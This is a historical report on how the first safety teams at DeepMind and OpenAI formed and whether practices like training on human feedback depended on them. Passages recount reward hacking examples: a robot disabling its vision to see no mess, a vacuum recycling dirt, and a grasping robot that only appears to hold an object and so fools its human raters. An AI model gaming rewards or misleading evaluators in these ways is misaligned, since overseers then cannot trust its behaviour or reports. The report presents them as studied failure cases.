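# Early safety researchers inside AI labs and the norms they set

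## What does it mean to say that a safety norm came from someone?

Between about 2016 and 2018, DeepMind and OpenAI hired their first researchers whose job was to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Google had bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014, and OpenAI had started in the United States as a non-profit in December 2015. In this report, "early safety teams" means these research groups and the policy team that OpenAI formed in the same years. Both companies are frontier labs, meaning they train AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

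Frontier labs now take a number of precautions that members of the early safety teams proposed or tried. It is harder to tell whether the labs take them because of those people. University researchers, critics of biased software and the companies' own lawyers worked on some of the same problems, and a precaution can also make a product easier to sell. The practices in question are these:

- Training on human feedback, or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback): a company trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer.
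- Staged release: a company releases smaller or restricted versions of a model first and uses the interval to study the risks. A related practice, structured access, lets people use a model through a controlled service without giving them its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.
- Red-teaming: a company assigns people or programs to make a system fail or do harm, so that it can find the faults.
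- Scaling policies: a company writes a rule tying stronger safeguards, or a halt, to stated levels of model capability. It applies the rule with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon.
- Safety documentation: a company publishes a model card or system card giving a model's or product's intended use, test results and known risks.

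### The setting in 2014 and 2015

Before these hires, nearly all the people who worried most about advanced AI were outside the companies building it. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), two institutes did almost all AI safety work in 2014: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, co-founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Together they spent $1.75 million. In January of that year, Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind. Press reports cited in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put the price at $400 million to $500 million, more than two hundred times what the two institutes spent.

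In *Superintelligence*, published that July, Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would be difficult to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals. Public figures took up the theme within months. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October, and Stephen Hawking warned in December that it could end the human race.

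Company founders and safety researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit then less than a year old. The institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists the participants, who included all three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Musk, Bostrom, and Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google. Several students who would become important later also took part, including Paul Christiano, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jacob Steinhardt. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was there, later called the meeting the turning point when top academics began to attend to AI risk.

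An open letter followed, asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" in fields from economics and law to computer security. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). A request this broad was easy to sign, and the list of signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes both Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Musk then gave $10 million, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round.

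On 11 December OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit with $1 billion in commitments. Sutskever was research director, and Musk and Sam Altman were co-chairs. Altman, an investor, had written in February that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The founders promised to encourage their researchers to publish papers and code, a policy that is in some tension with some of the practices listed above.

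### Two groups of researchers

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others who shared their worry are existential-safety researchers, who are mainly concerned with catastrophic or extinction-level harm from advanced AI. AI ethics researchers are mainly concerned with present harms such as bias, surveillance and lack of accountability. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes an ongoing dispute between the two groups. People on the ethics side object that speculative disasters draw money and talent away from people AI already harms. Engineers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes in how models are trained.

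Safety and ethics researchers do study different things. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared their papers and found that only safety researchers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk, while ethics researchers wrote far more about labour conditions and the environment. The two groups also seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both keyword lists, so the groups are less separate than the collaboration figure suggests. The data also begin after the early safety teams had formed, so they cannot show how far apart the groups were when the practices took shape.

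*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers over six years and overtook ethics, yet none of its 2,182 papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. With the field growing so fast, safety researchers probably write more of the histories too, which is a reason for care when those histories credit the field's own members.

### Norms and counterfactuals

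A norm is a practice that people expect labs to follow and criticise them for dropping, whether or not a law requires it. A common practice is not necessarily a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, a common habit that does not depend on what people expect of each other. Similarly, all frontier labs buy specialised chips, but nobody would criticise a lab that found another way to compute. Training on human feedback may not be a norm either, since a company might do it only because customers like the result.

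According to the encyclopedia entry, the social theorist Jon Elster argued that even when a norm serves some goal, this is usually not why it emerged. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by Finnemore and Sikkink, divides the life of a norm into emergence, a "cascade" of adoption, and internalisation, with different motives at work in each. The paper is about international politics, but norms at AI companies could follow the same course. For example, a researcher may start a practice out of fear of catastrophe, and the tenth company may adopt it because a large customer asked.

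Saying that a safety norm "came from" someone can mean that the person started the chain of events that led to it. It can also mean something stronger, that the norm would not have existed without that person. The stronger claim is counterfactual, since it depends on what would have happened had the early safety teams not existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* states the basic idea behind it: "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred".

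Only one of the two meanings applies in cases that philosophers call preemption. Suppose two children throw stones at a window. The first stone breaks it, and the second would have broken it a moment later. The first child broke the window, even though it would have broken anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts about such cases led the philosopher David Lewis to radically revise his counterfactual theory of causation, the best known of its kind. Similarly, an AI safety researcher can deserve full credit for inventing a practice that would have appeared without them.

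It also matters whether one imagines a world without these researchers or only without their teams. If DeepMind and OpenAI had never formed safety teams, the people in them would still have worked somewhere. Several key researchers had come from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, as AI Impacts noted, and they might have stayed there and published similar ideas. But outside the companies, they would have lacked access to unreleased models and a voice in the decision to release them.

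### Four kinds of evidence

Documents and interviews from the time are the natural place to start, because they show who proposed something, when, and for what stated reason. But documents may have been edited since. The founding announcement on OpenAI's website now expresses the hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the press release on the day it came out, and there the phrase ends "as is possible safely". Someone who read only the current page would not know that the founders had mentioned safety in that sentence. Dates can also be wrong. The open letter's page is now dated 28 October 2015, which is nine months too late. Some of what mattered also left little record. The organisers in San Juan admitted no press and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), allowed nobody to share a participant's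 statements without permission.

Interviews can reveal motives that a published paper leaves out. Roytburg and Miller present *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from June 2016, as a technical version of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, gave a different account in a conversation published that August (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He began with failures of real systems, such as speech recognisers that did terribly on accented speech and Google photo software that labelled people of colour as gorillas. AI ethics researchers would claim the second error as part of their own subject. Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but for the time being he wanted to stick to the kind of system that engineers were already building. This suggests that the agenda came partly from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns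 and partly from problems with existing systems.

Still, Amodei had to persuade machine-learning researchers, many of whom thought long-term worries were premature. Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu had compared such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That gave Amodei a reason to put the speech recogniser before superintelligence, whichever had come first in his own thinking.

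A second approach is to follow the people who carried a practice from one place to another. If a researcher leaves one lab and the next lab takes up the same practice within months, that person probably brought it. Christiano and Steinhardt attended the Puerto Rico meeting as students and were among Amodei's co-authors a year and a half later. But the participants also included a science-fiction novelist and a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, so attending the same meeting proves little about influence. Hiring can also mislead, because a company that has already decided to adopt a practice will look for somebody who knows how to run it. The new employee then arrives just before the practice begins and gets the credit for a decision that managers made earlier.

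Priority, meaning who did something first, is easier to establish and easier to overrate. Being first does not prove that someone was necessary, as the example of the two children at the window shows. Who counts as first also depends on how the thing is described. The Future of Life Institute calls its 2015 programme the first peer-reviewed one aimed at keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial. MIRI had been funding safety research for years before that, so the claim depends largely on the word "peer-reviewed". The record also favours organisations that publish. A company that tested its systems in private for years will seem to have started later than a rival that tested once and wrote a paper.

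Comparing labs that had early safety researchers with companies that didn't comes closest to showing whether a norm depended on those people. If a lab with no early safety team arrived at the same practice, the norm seems not to have needed the team. The comparison fails if that lab copied the practice, whether by reading published papers, hiring former staff, or responding to customers who had learned to expect it from the first lab. It is also hard to interpret a company's failure to adopt the practice, because a company without safety researchers may differ from OpenAI in its size, its business or its home country's laws. The strongest evidence comes from companies that acted before they could have known what the early teams were doing, or that left documents showing they had their own reasons.

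### Three verdicts

Each practice gets one of three verdicts: without the early safety teams, it would not have arisen, it would have come later or in a weaker form, or it would have come at about the same time. Delay matters because a precaution that arrives two years late may have missed several generations of models. The verdict concerns only the early safety teams, so a practice that AI ethics researchers would have brought into the labs on their own counts as one that would have come at about the same time, however much those researchers mattered.

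In an invented case, a lab called Alder starts publishing a log in March 2018 that records every time its models harmed someone. A member of its safety team had proposed the log in a memo that January. The researcher later moves to another lab, which starts its own log within six months. In 2021 a third company, Cedar, which has never employed a safety researcher, publishes one too. The memo, the move and the dates all suggest that the norm came from the researcher, but Cedar's log seems to show that it could have arisen without the researcher.

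Then Cedar's papers come to light. They might show that Cedar's staff took the headings of their log from Alder's, with no sign that anyone at Cedar had thought of such a log before. Cedar would then be no evidence of independent invention, and the practice probably would not have arisen without Alder's log. The papers might instead show that Cedar's lawyers, who had never heard of Alder's log, devised their own after a lawsuit in 2020 and recorded only harms to paying customers. In that case, without Alder's log, the practice would have come later and in a weaker form. Or the papers might include a complete draft from February 2018, a month before Alder published anything. Cedar's managers might have been about to release it when Alder's log appeared, then shelved it for three years. If so, a log would have appeared at about the same time without Alder's, though Alder's researcher would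 still have been the first to publish one.

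## How did DeepMind and OpenAI come to have safety teams?

### DeepMind's founders and first investors

Shane Legg was worried about advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that Legg's last slide laid out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Two years later Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" among technologies that could wipe out humanity, according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. He also gave even odds that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2028.

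Legg told TIME in 2023 that he would often talk to job applicants about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and what could go wrong. By AGI he meant an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and he wanted to see how comfortable each applicant was with it.

Some of DeepMind's investors had the same worry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, talked with Eliezer Yudkowsky for four hours in 2009 and became convinced that Yudkowsky's argument deserved to be taken seriously. In early 2011 Tallinn approached Demis Hassabis at a conference, and he later invested in DeepMind and joined its board as a result. At the San Juan conference in January 2015, Tallinn said he invested in AI startups so that he could "hang around in their kitchen" and talk about safety. He believed that he and Luke Nosek, who represented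 the venture firm Founders Fund, had persuaded the DeepMind team. But Legg had given his Halloween talk more than a year before Tallinn approached Hassabis, so at least one of the founders did not need to be persuaded.

DeepMind also raised money from an investor who did not share the worry about AI's dangers. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised early on. Thiel was also Yudkowsky's biggest donor, but he had said in 2009 that he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the new technology taking too long to arrive.

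When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it reportedly agreed to set up a board to review the safety and ethics of the company's AI. NZEDGE described the board as a condition of the sale. *Book review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, says Mustafa Suleyman pressed Google for the board harder than DeepMind's other leaders did. The founders therefore used some of their bargaining power on safety when they had the most of it. But a review board doesn't do research, and the press didn't notice that DeepMind was hiring safety researchers until almost three years later.

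### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In San Juan, Tallinn told the people who shared his concern that they needed to write code and design formal models, because AI researchers often mistook their arguments for "post-modernist babbling". Seventeen months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) came close to what he had asked for. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a Google AI lab separate from DeepMind. Their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI.

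Their subject was accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They picked five problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately, and illustrated each with a robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and its instructions don't mention vases.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
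- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the office staff about every object. It has to learn the difference from a few answers.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting the wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

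Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has written down the wrong goal. Scalable oversight concerns a designer who can recognise good behaviour but can't practically check it often. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the goal is right, and the harm comes from how the robot learns or from situations it has never seen.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned the worry about side effects, for example, into a research problem. Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, such as a vase, so the paper considered penalising the robot for change in general. The simplest penalty is d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the present state, s_i, and an initial state, s_0. A robot trained with it would also resist changes made by other people, because those increase the distance too. A better penalty compares the future under the robot's plan with the future under a "null"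 policy, π_null, in which the robot stands still. But standing still can also cause harm, for instance if the robot is holding a heavy box.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discussed penalising "empowerment", which measures in bits how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. Suppose a robot can either press or not press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes. Because there are only two options, the button counts as one bit of empowerment, and the penalty for it would be very small.

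*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* probably made the subject respectable mainly because researchers could work on its problems without having an opinion about superintelligence. The paper cited Bostrom's book but said that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It connected each problem to work that machine-learning researchers already knew, drawing on 170 papers by the count of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). The authors' records also gave engineers who would not read a philosopher on the dangers of AI less excuse to ignore them. Amodei, for example, had helped to lead the development of Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser built at Baidu that *MIT Technology Review* named among the breakthrough technologies of 2016.

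*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* became a standard reference. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* describes its list of problems as commonly cited, but compares three of them with real cases and looks for aspects that such frameworks neglect. The original paper's definition of an accident is limited because it starts from what the designer wanted. If a surveillance system harms people by doing exactly what its designer intended, the harm doesn't count as an accident. AI ethics researchers had good reason to think that AI safety, which had only recently become respectable, left out much of what they studied.

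### DeepMind's team

In November 2016 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into an AI safety group, and that it was unclear when the group had formed. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark. Leike was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. On his website he described his research problems as "orthogonal to capability", meaning that he studied what goals a system should have rather than how to make it more powerful. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and physics to decision-making. Legg led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety.

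A year later the three recruits, Legg and four others published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small simulated worlds for testing whether a learning agent behaves safely. In one, the agent has to reach its destination without doing anything irreversible on the way. "Concrete Problems" had already raised side effects, safe exploration and reward gaming, so DeepMind's staff were now running experiments on questions that people at other institutions had framed. They added some that were closer to the older fears about superintelligence, such as whether an agent will let people interrupt it.

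The team opened a public blog in September 2018. In *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), Krakovna announced the blog's first article, by Ortega and Vishal Maini, which divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains the division using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner.

Specification is the problem of getting a system to pursue what its designer wants. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. Ortega and Maini compared such failures to King Midas, as Analytics India Magazine recounted, and distinguished between ideal, design and revealed specifications. For the vacuum cleaner, the ideal specification is a clean floor, the design specification is a reward for each bit of dirt, and the revealed specification is what the machine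 actually does, which is recycle dirt.

Robustness means that a system stays safe in conditions its designers did not prepare it for. A vacuum cleaner that has never encountered a vase may break one because it has not learned that vases are fragile. Assurance means that people can understand and control a system, for example by finding out why the vacuum cleaner chose its route and by switching it off when something goes wrong. Assurance is the part of DeepMind's agenda closest to later practices such as testing models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results, although "Concrete Problems" did not give it its own heading.

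### OpenAI's team

OpenAI's founders began with a worry about who would build AGI. Before the organisation existed, Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in an email quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. He wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". An organisation founded on this reasoning had to offer something Google did not, and safety was an obvious candidate.

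Amodei left Google for OpenAI in about July 2016, within weeks of publishing "Concrete Problems". In the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin 2017), he said he had come for the talented researchers and because it was a good place to think about safety alongside existing AI research. A year after he arrived, OpenAI had about 55 employees, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with another researcher due to join in a few weeks. The two were already working with Legg and Leike at DeepMind, and the two groups had just published a joint paper on training AI systems from human preferences.

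Amodei's opinions made him easy for an AI company to employ. He thought AGI might destroy humanity, but he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought it probably would. He told Wiblin there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it came closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire. He was not trying to slow AI down, and said that his research might speed it up a little.

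Amodei also found uses for his colleagues' other projects. One of them, Universe, let an AI agent play thousands of browser games. He was excited about it because he could study the problem of distributional shift by training an agent on one racing game and seeing how it misbehaved when moved to another.

The safety team spent a little of its time on strategy, such as how AI laboratories might cooperate with each other and with governments. Jack Clark, a former journalist, built a separate policy team, and Miles Brundage later joined it from the Future of Humanity Institute. Clark (2018) focused on ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI progress when he testified to a US House subcommittee that April. The first two are closer to the usual concerns of AI ethics researchers than to human extinction. OpenAI's policy staff evidently did not think they had to choose between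 the two sets of problems, at least when addressing Congress.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

OpenAI's safety staff gained an ally on the board in March 2017, when Holden Karnofsky, the executive director of Open Philanthropy, became a director of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, which directed Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's giving, also recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that Karnofsky would oversee safety and governance with one other board member and planned to visit the office about once a week.

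Open Philanthropy said it was paying for influence. It wanted to be close to a company that was trying to build transformative AI, employed leading researchers and was advancing the state of the art, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It expected that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would likely have far more say over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. Karnofsky planned to argue for more alignment research (how to make AI systems do what people want) and for serious analysis of future policy problems.

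The announcement ended with the unusual disclosure that Amodei and Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the best candidates, so the group advising it included two employees of OpenAI, the company it chose. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing these facts, but they weaken its claim that OpenAI stood out on the merits.

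Critics asked what OpenAI was getting in return. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, pointed out that the $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. If OpenAI didn't need the money, he argued, it must have wanted the endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he argued that future donors would take it as a sign that OpenAI was a safety organisation. One reader replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed an endorsement. Another doubted that OpenAI had already received the pledged $1 billion.

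The doubt about the billion was justified. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk acknowledged that he had donated $38 million. A lawyer for OpenAI noted that Musk had stopped giving $5 million a quarter in May 2017, two months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. By then, the grant's $10 million a year was a great deal of money for OpenAI. This undermines the argument from the low price, but it strengthens another objection that Hoffman made in reply to his readers. He believed that OpenAI was increasing the risk from AI, in which case a grant large enough to help it grow was a poor way to promote safety.

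Insiders have since described what the board seat achieved only in general terms, and none of their accounts identifies a decision that would have gone differently without Karnofsky. Someone involved on the funders' side later wrote that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. The same person thought that without the grant OpenAI would probably have raised its next round of money sooner or received more from its other donors. According to a second-hand report, an Open Philanthropy researcher credited the seat with positive changes but could not describe them because of confidentiality agreements.

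Open Philanthropy had originally disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might turn out to be safer, but by the time of the grant it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. So OpenAI's leaders had begun to move away from openness before Karnofsky joined the board, when Amodei and Christiano were already on the staff, and his joining can't have started the shift.

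### Musk's departure and the Charter

Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI as an intern in September 2017, testified at the 2026 trial about a February 2018 all-staff meeting where Musk explained why he was leaving the board. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk told the 50 or 60 employees that Tesla would be competing with OpenAI for engineers. He was also unhappy that OpenAI had not overtaken DeepMind, and wanted to move faster on his own.

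Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race to build AGI. Achiam told him that a race would be unsafe. He testified that Musk "snapped and called me a jackass". At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy of a golden jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". According to The American Bazaar (2026), the trophy came from Amodei and David Luan, and the judge declined to admit it into evidence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled the same meeting. According to KTVU, he testified that Musk had refused to work on safety because the most important thing was to catch up.

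Both witnesses had reasons to make OpenAI look good. Achiam owned a stake in the company worth more than $10 million according to two of these reports, and more than $50 million according to KTVU, while Brockman's could be worth $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers wanted to discredit Musk's image as a champion of AI safety. The jury did not have to decide who cared more about safety, because it found that Musk had sued too late. When asked on the stand about calling the safety team "jackasses", Musk came across as disingenuous, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*.

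Someone who distrusts this picture of Musk can still accept the less dramatic parts of the story. By early 2018 OpenAI had employees whom their colleagues considered safety staff. They were willing to question the organisation's most famous backer in front of everyone, and a senior researcher rewarded one of them for it. Questioning Musk took less courage than it sounds, though, because he was leaving. The testimony contains little evidence of how the same people fared when they disagreed with managers who were staying.

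OpenAI published its Charter two months later. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported it on 10 April, mainly as a sign that the company was "all-in on AGI". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

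This was close to what the safety staff had argued for in February, but no document links the two, and OpenAI wrote that it had been refining the strategy for two years. The promise also required OpenAI to give up nothing in 2018. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, and it left the details to future agreements. In the same document, it insisted on staying at the cutting edge, arguing that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI left the promise to assist a rival out of the new principles it published in April 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

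The clause on publishing had consequences sooner. OpenAI still intended to publish most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. This qualified the founders' 2015 promise to encourage publication. Staff who wanted to withhold work could now cite the organisation's own policy.

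### Why the companies let them in

Reputation seems to have had little to do with why DeepMind formed a safety team. Business Insider pieced together the 2016 hires from a tweet, a LinkedIn profile and personal websites, and DeepMind did not respond to its request for comment. A company that wanted a safety team for publicity would have announced it. Reputation mattered more to OpenAI, which presented itself as the safer alternative to a corporate laboratory and would have looked foolish if nobody there worked on safety.

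Funders encouraged safety work at both companies but did not start either team. Legg had already formed his views when Tallinn became involved with DeepMind, and Amodei and Christiano had formed theirs before Open Philanthropy's money reached OpenAI. The funders' support may still have made the teams larger or harder to close. OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy for safety money, which suggests that its managers knew such research could attract donors.

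Recruiting probably counted for more. In 2016 the laboratories were competing for a small number of excellent machine-learning researchers, some of whom cared about safety. OpenAI would have wanted Amodei even if he had never written about safety. "Concrete Problems" had six authors, and three of them, including both lead authors, worked at Google Brain. Amodei left almost immediately for OpenAI, where he expected to be able to work on safety. Once he was there, he could attract others. He told Wiblin that staff disagreed about how much anyone could usefully do about safety so early, but that most were supportive.

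The founders' beliefs are the best-documented cause. Legg and Altman had both stated their fears publicly before they founded their companies, when doing so was more likely to damage their credibility than to attract customers. But their beliefs do not explain the timing. Legg gave his Halloween talk in 2009, and the first reports of safety hires at DeepMind came seven years later. In the meantime, the Future of Life Institute had begun paying researchers to work on safety, and "Concrete Problems" had described experiments that machine-learning researchers would recognise as their own kind of work. A founder who wanted a safety team in 2010 would have struggled to find people to hire or to decide what they should work on.

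## Did training on human feedback need safety researchers?

The early safety teams are best known for a training method they developed together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) showed how to teach an AI system a goal that nobody had written down. Amodei and Tom Brown at OpenAI, and Legg and Miljan Martic at DeepMind, also co-wrote the paper.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. A programmer usually has to define the reward with a formula, such as the score in a video game. But it isn't clear what formula would reward a robot for scrambling an egg, and a slightly wrong one could lead to reward hacking. A person could instead watch the robot and score everything it does, but the systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The two teams reduced the time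 a person had to spend giving feedback to between half an hour and five hours.

### How the method works

A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or decline to compare them. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then practises by itself, and the reward model supplies the reward. The person occasionally compares new clips so that the reward model stays accurate as the agent's behaviour changes.

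Let R1 be the total reward that the reward model gives the first clip, and R2 the total for the second. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

where exp(R) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. If R1 is 2 and R2 is 1, then exp(R1) is about 7.39 and exp(R2) about 2.72, so the chance is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Chess ratings work similarly: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

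Each choice then corrects the reward model. The model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip, the error is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person picks the second, the error is −log(0.27), or about 1.31, and training pushes R1 down and R2 up. To allow for careless mistakes, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

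### Robots and Atari games

The teams tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the real score from the agent. With 700 human choices, the agent did nearly as well on the robot tasks as one that could see the score. The Atari results, with 5,500 choices, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q\*bert, it never learned to clear the first level.

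The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that they also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, and that the resulting flips were less elegant. Human judgement had also become cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing for an Atari game.

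Some of the failures were the kind that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had warned about. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) described a Pong agent that, when people stopped giving feedback too early, learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win the point. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More feedback would have fixed the first problem but not the second, because the people giving the feedback mistakenly believed the robot was holding the object. The researchers had to add thick lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

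### From backflips to ChatGPT

From early on, Christiano wanted to use the method on language models. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled trying a prototype in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, who later created the first GPT language model at OpenAI. The prototype didn't look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then and, in 2018, started a larger team to apply the method to language models.

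*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the team's first results. The co-authors included Amodei, Christiano, Irving, Brown and Radford. The team trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After 5,000 comparisons, it could continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, possibly because the people judging it used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

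A language model that is rewarded for approval can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, an idea they took from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the text y written in response to x, π(y|x) is the probability that the new model writes that text, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model writes it. If training has made a text twice as probable, the penalty is β × log(2), or about 0.69β. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

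Irving later moved to DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons from people to whom they gave much closer guidance. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Longer summaries accounted for some of the improvement, but not most of it. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI.

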